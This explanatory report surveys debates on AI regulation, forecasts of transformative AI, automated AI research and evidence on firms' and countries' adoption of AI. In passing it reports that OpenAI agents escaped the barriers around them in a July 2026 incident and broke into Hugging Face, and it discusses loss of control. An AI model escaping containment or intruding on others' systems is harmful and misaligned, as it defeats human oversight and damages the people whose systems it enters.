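The charge is weak evidence about whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a true warning. Sacks himself said it was legitimate to worry that AI might grow beyond human control, though he thought companies exaggerated the danger. He has since said his biggest worry is a company training superintelligence to feel free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein".

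Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI suspects Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. According to Common Dreams, he noted that the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe were imminent. This doesn't fit Sacks's picture of a company that wants a powerful regulator, though a weak federal law that replaces strict state laws would also suit a large company. As a test, Bullock proposes that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

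### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to letting AI companies design their own supervision. An evaluator invited by a company can only make requests, while bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in the bank and the government can impose heavy fines.

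Money makes this worse. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company employees beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs there, and may go easy on the company in the meantime. If the industry matches those salaries, evaluators depend on it for their income. Karpf compares the arrangement to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

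Amodei's November proposals would resolve much of this. Evaluators would work for the government or be licensed by it, companies would have to admit them, and a regulator could block a model. Amodei doesn't address how evaluators would be paid. Governments could charge the companies a fee and pay the evaluators themselves, and could bar evaluators from joining a company they had recently inspected. Until there is such a law, Karpf's objection still applies. thezvi reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but haven't given them as much access as employees, partly to protect company secrets.

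### Could better engineering be enough?

Another reply is that the companies should fix their systems without slowing down. *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, argues that Americans should demand safer AI without letting governments decide how fast innovators work. The column notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, because of fears about fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and it did no great harm.

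The July attack partly supports this view. OpenAI's agents got out because the barriers around them failed, and engineers can build better barriers. Amodei also thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies work. The GPT-2 episode shows that people in the industry can raise false alarms, so it is fair to ask them for evidence. The break-ins of 2026 are stronger evidence than anything OpenAI had in 2019, though.

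But engineering takes time. Anthropic says that delaying its next model helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times. A company that stops to do such work may lose customers to one that doesn't, so people who want better engineering can end up calling for a slower pace.

Engineers also learn from failure. Flying became safe over many decades because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed their designs. That works for AI as long as the failures are small enough to survive, as they were in July. If the first serious loss of control were permanent, engineers could not learn from it and would have to get the design right beforehand. People who think engineering is enough therefore need to believe either that smaller failures will give enough warning of serious ones, or that engineers can foresee the serious ones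 without that warning.

### What Americans prefer

In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. This is a better test of opinion than asking whether AI is moving too fast, because respondents had to weigh rules against speed. But the question combined AI safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of data security.

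That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter against superintelligence, published its own poll, in which 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the gap is very large. Both polls came before the break-ins of 2026.

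Democratic victories in the November 2026 midterm elections and growing public concern have made AI safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

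## The case that transformative change is not near

People who expect transformative change to take decades see little reason for haste or alarm. They claim that AI will improve slowly and that society will be slow to use it. The evidence from 2026 supports the claim about society much better than the claim about AI.

### From invention to reorganisation

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as a separate species, which they think optimists and pessimists both tend to do.

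In their account, progress has four stages that move at different speeds. Narayanan illustrated these stages in slides for a World Bank conference. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor that runs on one is a product. Adoption begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps. Reorganisation comes last, perhaps when software is so cheap that everybody has programs made for their own needs. A laboratory can release a better model within months, but adoption and reorganisation take years or decades.

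Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. At first, many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

A promising model can also make a bad product. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers found that it had missed two thirds of the cases at one hospital system. Mistakes like this are a good reason for hospitals to adopt AI slowly, so some of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor predict is desirable.

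People took up chatbots much faster than factories took up motors, though. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a September 2025 companion guide that trying a chatbot is very different from changing how one works. The month before, Altman had reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used its more capable reasoning models on a given day. But that share rose to 7% within days of GPT-5's launch, when OpenAI began choosing the model for its users. A better product can evidently speed up adoption a lot when it requires no reorganisation.

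The guide also argued that AI would remain subject to outside limits, such as laws and the need for real-world tests, even if it began to improve itself. Two months later, its authors and some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, published a list of points on which they agreed. In it, the guide's authors conceded that AI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed "strong AGI" in the near future. So the thesis that there is plenty of time depends partly on what the laboratories can build, as well as on how slowly everyone else changes.

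### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) estimates how much AI will raise productivity over ten years. He uses Hulten's theorem, which gives the effect on a whole economy of small changes in one part of it. If haircuts make up 1% of the economy and become 10% cheaper to provide, the whole economy gains 0.1%. For AI, the gain is the share of tasks affected, weighted by their value, times the average cost saving on those tasks.

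Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could do or help with about 20% of work. Using a study of computer vision, he assumes that firms will find AI profitable for only 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. In experiments with tasks such as writing and customer support, AI cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected work, so the total cost of that work falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

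American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, so the gain Acemoglu predicts equals about four months of ordinary growth. He thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks. His estimate for GDP is closer to 1%, because firms would also invest more, while Goldman Sachs predicted 7%, according to MIT Sloan.

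The 23% is the easiest of Acemoglu's inputs to doubt in 2026. It comes from a time when a firm often had to pay for a separate vision system for each job, while one general model can now do many jobs. The savings may be larger too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Doubling a worker's productivity halves the time each job takes, which would cut total costs by about 27%. At 1.4 times, the saving is almost the same as Acemoglu's.

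| Assumption | Share of tasks | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI pays for half the work it could help with | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| The same, and workers are twice as productive | 10% | 27% | 2.7% |
| AI pays for all the work it could help with, and workers are twice as productive | 20% | 27% | 5.4% |
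| AI can help with twice as much work, and workers are twice as productive | 40% | 27% | 10.8% |

The larger savings estimates rely on workers' self-reports, which are weak evidence. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's method to a wider range of occupations and estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Even the estimate in the bottom row of the table would add only about one percentage point a year to growth, which would roughly match America's best decades since 1945.

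But the method counts only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu dismisses such possibilities in a single sentence, and suggests that using more computing in research could double the growth rate of productivity. If that lasted ten years, output would be 21% higher than otherwise, more than thirty times the gain Acemoglu estimates. Nobody has shown that it will happen, but an estimate of AI's total effect needs to include some chance of it.

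The method is also unreliable for large changes. If AI did 20% of all work for free and people moved to the other 80%, the economy could produce at most 25% more. If AI did 95% for free, the same people could produce up to 20 times as much. Acemoglu's estimate is a reasonable guess about AI like the systems of 2024, but it is little help in judging AI that could do nearly everything. The dispute is largely about how soon that kind of AI will exist.

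### Can AI research run itself?

AI could become that capable quickly if it took over AI research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that this is close. He relies on OpenAI's records of how often its models completed research tasks with and without help. Without help, they succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, their success rate was 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, and the result for July alone was similar. In METR's tests of coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate at a task length of three hours.

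Suppose a project requires an AI to complete 32 tasks in a row, about a day's work for a person, and the AI has an 86% chance of succeeding at each. It finishes the whole project less than 1% of the time. If it notices every failure and can retry each task once, it finishes 53% of the time. An AI's success on long projects therefore depends heavily on whether it can find its own mistakes.

Naam admits that his comparison isn't like for like. An OpenAI researcher may give the model a hint to save time, even if it would have succeeded eventually, and real tasks, unlike benchmark tasks, come with unclear instructions. Still, this is among the best public evidence on how AI performs in actual research. Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. Its models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks, but completed none entirely on their own.

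Cunningham and eight other economists modeled whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding people and chips. Better AI speeds up research, but each improvement is usually harder to find than the one before. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% and think it is rising.

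Their numbers imply that doubling the efficiency of AI methods adds about 4.5 points to the index, and that the next doubling needs about twice as much research. If each point makes research 15% more productive, the better AI makes it about twice as productive overall, so the next doubling takes no longer than the last. If each point adds only 9%, research becomes one and a half times as productive, and the next doubling takes a third longer.

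People who agree that the feedback is too weak today to sustain itself disagree widely about how much stronger it would have to be. Naam thinks it would have to be five to ten times stronger, whereas Cunningham's figure would have to rise by only two thirds. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

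A company might also cross the threshold without noticing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Suppose an improvement worth 10 units leads to another worth 9 in one laboratory and 11 in a second. After one round, the two laboratories would be hard to tell apart by their benchmark scores. After ten rounds at the same rates, the improvements would be worth 3.5 units in the first laboratory and 26 in the second.

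Several things could keep the feedback weak. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than final training runs. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that assigning more agents to a problem will bring more repetition and waste. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI cannot become good at most jobs without practice, and that AI companies lack the data to provide it. If so, an AI could be superb at training models but poor at running a factory.

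According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is enough like mathematics for AI to master it just as suddenly. He notes that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a computer can often check a proof with little computation, whereas a new way to train a large model may need an expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it works.

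### What forecasters expect

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, when artificial general intelligence would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. To qualify, an AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that surpassed nearly all programmers and biologists but not nearly all judges would not qualify, though it might already transform the economy or escape control.

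Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, by then, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Together, the two answers imply a chance of roughly 40% that AGI arrives by 2050, 40% that it arrives later in the century, and 20% that it does not arrive before 2100.

Forecasters who expect rapid change often choose an easier milestone. The head of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This could happen decades before AI outperforms the best judges and teachers, so forecasts for the two milestones disagree less than their dates suggest.

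In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute also concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Experts who are wrong about benchmarks may still be right about 2050, because benchmarks contain few of the messy tasks that fill most jobs. But the known mistakes all underestimate progress, which is a reason to shift the panel's long-range dates somewhat earlier.

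### Tests that became too easy

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best model's horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts later growth at about ten times a year, up from three times before 2024, though it forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

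A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and most of those are software tasks with clear goals, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two days in an office. METR itself wrote in 2025 that AI was clearly improving very fast in some sense, but that it was unclear how this progress related to real-world impact. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes attempts to test messier work, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The size and nature of the gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy work is still one of the main disagreements about timelines.

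Other tests have become obsolete even faster. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without instructions, came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and 99.9% with memory tools that OpenAI had designed. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

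In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. This uncertainty doesn't favour the view that transformative change is far off. If a model gets nearly every question right, nobody can tell from the test whether its ability is just above the level of the hardest question or far above it.

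### Inside the laboratories

The companies' own measures of AI-led research are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. In September, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

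Output figures can also overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, and each project still needs as much of their other work, then even instant code would only let them finish twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a version of this argument. Engineers may be using much of the extra code to test ideas that weren't worth testing when code took longer to write.

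The most informative evidence comes from an outside review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on a version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

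This finding seriously weakens the claim that AI isn't speeding up its own development. In September Naam could still argue that progress wasn't accelerating. Even many people who worry about fast progress had expected less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

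But the estimate depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check whether bottlenecks lie ahead.

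Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress only doubled. Even if their estimate is accurate, both figures are consistent with AI speeding up about 55% of the work while the rest takes as long as before. In that case, making AI infinitely fast at the same 55% would raise the total speed-up only from 2 to 2.2. Much larger gains would require AI to take over the other 45%, for example by choosing which experiments to run or reducing the number needed. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

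METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Fast models and slow economies

Since 2023, AI has proved famous theorems, but it has not doubled economic growth. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a small gain but twice what Acemoglu expects for the whole economy over ten.

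Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* notes that America has slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade ago, although AI can now do remarkable mathematics. One explanation is that rules, habits and physical work hold back the benefits. If rules and habits are the main obstacle, growth could pick up quickly once organisations change. Another explanation is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and is less useful than people thought, in which case growth may never pick up much.

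Slow adoption helps a poor country or a hospital that adopts AI late, because it leaves time to learn from others, but it is less reassuring about hacking or loss of control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July didn't need customers or a reorganised economy to do so. A dangerous model can do harm while its developer is still testing it in the laboratory, years before it affects productivity statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that society should strengthen its defences, but defenders also take time to adopt new tools.

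Even if models stopped improving tomorrow, firms could still spend ten years finding uses for the ones they have, and some workers would lose their jobs to existing systems.

### What would settle the argument

Some of the evidence will arrive within a year or two. The most useful evidence would show whether AI can do research without people, whether it can learn messy work, and whether firms gain enough from it to show up in national statistics.

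| What to watch | A result that favours gradual change | A result that favours rapid change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research tasks inside AI companies | Models still need help with most tasks that take a person a day | Models finish four in five week-long tasks alone |
| Progress with a fixed number of people and chips | It slows as ideas become harder to find | It keeps accelerating |
| Untidy work, such as running a shop | Models remain much worse at it than at code and mathematics | Models improve at it about as quickly |
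| Executives' reports | Most still see no effect on productivity by 2029 | Most see large gains after reorganising |
| American productivity growth | It stays near 2% a year | It exceeds 4% for several years |

Only the AI companies can supply the figures on research tasks and on progress with fixed resources. Cunningham and colleagues have asked them to publish how much of their research budget goes to staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Productivity statistics will probably show the effects last, because firms often spend heavily on a new technology before it pays. A government that waits for those statistics could learn years after the companies did that AI research had become self-sustaining.

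## Do early adopters gain, and can late ones catch up?

Studies of individual firms can reveal the effects of AI years before national statistics do. By late 2026, such studies had found small average gains from adoption and heavy early losses in some factories. There is much less evidence on whether an early lead lasts, because few researchers have followed firms for long after they adopted AI.

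### Widespread use, small effects

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). They found that 69% of firms used AI, but that it had raised productivity by an average of only 0.29% over the previous three years, since 89% of executives saw no effect.

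That average is rough, because the executives chose from five broad answers. The researchers counted every "small" gain (under 5%) as 2.5% and every larger one as 7.5%. If the 89% gained nothing, the other firms gained about 2.6% on average. But an executive can easily miss a gain of 1% when sales rise and fall for other reasons, so some of the 89% may have gained a little.

Many of these firms also use AI very little. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a firm counted as a user even if it only used a chatbot to write text. Sixty percent still expected no effect on productivity over the next three years.

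Evidence from Denmark doesn't rely on executives' impressions. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations in which chatbots ought to be useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, and compared how these changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

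After two years they found no effect on either, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the study, found the same for early adopters and for workplaces that had invested heavily. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not grow or shrink compared with the others, so if they were taking many customers from slower rivals, they were doing it without extra staff.

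Workers did report benefits. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained people to use it, 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, so their employers may have got more work for the same pay, which would be a gain for an early adopter. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't test this because their financial data on firms ended in 2022.

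### Better firms or better tools?

A firm that uses AI may do well because of AI, or it may have adopted AI because it was already well run. Suppose ten well-run firms produce 120 units per worker, ten badly run firms produce 100, and AI has no effect on output. Eight of the well-run firms adopt it, along with two of the others. The adopters then average 116 units and the non-adopters 104, so a researcher who compared the two groups would find a 12% advantage that AI did not cause.

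*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 12,000 firms from 2019 to 2024. European firms that used AI had about 16% higher sales per employee than firms of similar size and age in the same country and industry. The difference fell to 2.8% once the researchers also accounted for assets, investment, profits and debt, so most of the original gap had little to do with AI.

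Those controls can't capture everything that makes a firm good, so the researchers tried another approach. They matched each European firm with five similar American ones and predicted that it would use AI if most of those five did. The European firms they predicted would use AI were 4.1% more productive than the rest. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 8%.

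The authors call the 4% a causal effect, which is probably too confident. They chose the American matches partly by whether a firm introduced new products and formally monitored its own performance, but their final comparison doesn't hold either constant. A European firm that monitors itself carefully will tend to have American matches that use AI, and it may be more productive because of the monitoring rather than the AI.

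The survey question covered "big data analytics" as well as AI, and about two-thirds of the period came before ChatGPT. So the 4% doesn't show what a firm would gain by buying a chatbot today.

The gain also depended on size. It was about 8% in firms with at least 250 employees and 4% in those with 50 to 249, while smaller firms showed no reliable gain. Firms that spent more on training gained more too. Each extra percentage point of training investment, measured against the firm's total assets, added about 5.9% to the effect of AI, compared with 2.4% for software and data. (A percentage point of total assets is a lot to spend on training.)

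It isn't clear that better firms always adopt AI first. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use it. But McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that earlier productivity did not predict use among American factories in 2021. In Denmark, firms' recorded characteristics explained only 1.3% of the differences in whether employers encouraged workers in the same occupation to use chatbots. The bias from better firms adopting first may therefore be large in some studies and small in others, and no single correction will remove it from all of them.

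### The dip before the gain

Economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for a pattern in which a new technology lowers measured productivity a little, then raises it well above its starting point, so its graph looks like the letter J.

One reason is the way statisticians measure output. Suppose a factory has 100 workers who make 100 machines a month, and it takes ten of them off the line for a year to redesign the work around AI. It now makes 90 machines a month with the same workforce, so its measured productivity falls 10%. The ten workers are producing a better way of working, but statisticians don't count that as output. If the redesigned factory later makes 115 machines a month, its productivity appears to jump 28% in a year, although it has risen only 15% since the start.

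The other reason is that the new system may actually work badly at first. A machine that adjusts its own settings has to try some poor ones. Managers may keep the old production line running in case the new one fails, or hold more half-finished goods in case one stage stops.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this second kind of loss in American manufacturing. It uses data collected with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021, before chatbots became common, so it mainly covers tools such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will break. Factories that used more AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut their workforce.

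The size of the loss depends heavily on the method.

| Comparison | Change linked to a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use |
| --- | --- |
| Factories in 2021, after allowing for size, equipment, management and other differences | 1.3% lower productivity |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017, across about 55,000 manufacturers | About 2% lower productivity |
| Factories in 2021 that used more AI because their managers saw no shortage of AI skills | 44% lower productivity |

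The last estimate is meant to capture factories that adopted AI for some reason other than expecting a large gain. It applies to only about 3% of the sample, and these factories tended to have less digital information than average, which probably made AI harder to use. Overconfidence is another possible explanation, which the authors don't rule out. A manager who sees no shortage of AI skills may be overconfident, and may therefore run projects badly. The 44% is therefore a poor guide to what a typical factory should expect, though it suggests that some did very badly.

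An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of the J-curve. The December 2025 version says it doesn't aim to give definitive causal estimates, which is more reasonable.

Older factories lost the most. Many had good habits that did not depend on computers, such as making sure everybody on the factory floor knew the production targets and letting ordinary workers review the performance figures. After adopting AI, older factories dropped some of these habits, and McElheran and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about half of their loss. An old firm can therefore adopt early and still be overtaken by a young one that has fewer such habits to lose.

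The later gains in the J-curve are less certain than the initial dip. Firms that used AI in 2017 had faster growth in jobs, sales and sales per worker over the next four years. Among young factories, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use was associated with about 2% more productivity growth. Based on such results, MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* describes the initial decline as temporary.

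But these figures include only firms that survived until 2021. Suppose ten factories that make 100 units each adopt AI, two of them close because of the early losses, and the other eight grow by 10%. The figures would show only the 10% growth, even though the total output of the original ten fell from 1,000 units to 880. People outside the Census Bureau can't easily tell how much this distorts the real results, since some firms close in any period with or without AI. But a company with little cash should not assume that early losses will lead to later growth.

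### More code than anyone can check

Software companies adopted generative AI earlier and more fully than almost anyone else, so they are the best example of what happens when one part of a job becomes much faster.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company whose management had set a "2x" target for their output. It measures work in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code that a colleague normally checks before they go in. AI came to write about 90% of these requests. The number of requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

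As the company's total number of changes tripled, the share that a human checked fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The number that no human had checked therefore rose about ninefold. The company accepted AI's changes as often as other changes, which is mildly reassuring, but a change can pass review and still cause trouble a year later.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A rival that adopts these tools a year late may therefore trail by much less in products than in lines of code.

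Large companies have had a similar experience with profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before. The share of firms that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Some of the rest may be in the dip of the J-curve. Others may have cut their costs but then had to cut their prices, which passed the benefit to their customers. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it had little reason to play down the profits.

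### Which countries are ahead

A country's rank in AI adoption depends on what is counted. Microsoft counts people who use AI, while the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use it. The Anthropic Economic Index compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population.

| Measure | What counts as use | Result for the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
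| Census Bureau, December 2025 | A business reports using AI | 18% of businesses |
| Yotzov and colleagues, late 2025 | A senior executive picks at least one AI technology from a list | 78% of firms |
| Microsoft, early 2026 | A working-age person uses AI, for work or anything else | 31.3% of people |
| Anthropic Economic Index, September 2025 | A person or company uses Claude | 3.6 times what its population would predict |

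The first two figures both describe American businesses at about the same time, but one is more than four times the other. Yotzov and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in wording, timing and the mix of firms and respondents. Their own list included robots and driverless vehicles as well as chatbots. A gap between one survey's figure for America and another survey's figure for China therefore probably reflects differences between the surveys more than differences between the countries.

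Changes over time within one survey are more informative. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the Census figure reached 22% within eight months. In Britain, Yotzov finds that the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year. Laggards have sometimes moved even faster. Aldasoro and colleagues report that in European countries with less developed financial markets, the share of firms using AI or big data rose from 17% in 2021 to 27% in 2022. It then stayed flat for two years, and the gap with richer neighbours opened again.

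None of the four measures captures how much work AI does, which may be the most important thing to know if earlier technologies are any guide. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) looked at technologies that spread over the past two centuries and measured how many years each took to arrive in a country and how intensively people used it afterwards. Poor countries steadily reduced the delay in arrival but fell further behind in intensity of use.

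On their account, the late arrival of technology explains a significant part of the growing income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, and the widening gap in intensity of use explains it in the twentieth. Aldasoro and colleagues cite an estimate that gaps in technology diffusion account for at least 25% of differences in income between countries. Higher income may also lead to greater use of technology, because rich countries can afford more tractors and telephones.

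How fully a country uses a technology can matter more than when it starts. Suppose a technology raises a country's income by 10% once it is in full use, and the rise takes 20 years. One country starts ten years late but eventually uses the technology fully. Another starts on time but only ever gets half the benefit. After 30 years, each has lost the equivalent of one year's income. The late country has then caught up, but the other keeps losing 5% of a year's income every year.

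AI arrives almost everywhere at once, since anyone with an internet connection can try a chatbot on the day of its release unless the company or the government blocks it. But how deeply people use it varies widely. In September 2025, Anthropic found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as their population would predict, and people in India 0.27 times as much. Claude is only one product, and many Indians may prefer another. Still, the danger for a poor country is probably shallow use over decades rather than a late start. Ding's history of machine tools and engineers supports the same conclusion.

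### What a year's wait is worth

A firm that adopts AI next year may pay less for it. Suppose adoption costs $1 million today or $500,000 in a year and brings in $300,000 a year, and the firm could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere.

To have $500,000 in a year, the firm needs to set aside about $455,000 now, so waiting saves it about $545,000 in today's money. But it also gives up the first $300,000 of benefits (treated, for simplicity, as if they arrived at once). Waiting therefore leaves the firm about $245,000 ahead, and it should adopt now only if being late would do more lasting harm than that, for example because customers leave and don't return.

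Waiting soon stops being worthwhile, even if the cost keeps halving. A year later, the firm can pay $500,000 immediately or $250,000 the year after. Waiting again would save it about $273,000 in present value at that point but lose it $300,000 in benefits, so it should adopt.

The example assumes that the whole cost halves, which is rarely true. Prices of AI models have fallen much faster than that. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. But firms usually move to better models and give them longer tasks, so a firm's bill can rise while the price of each token falls.

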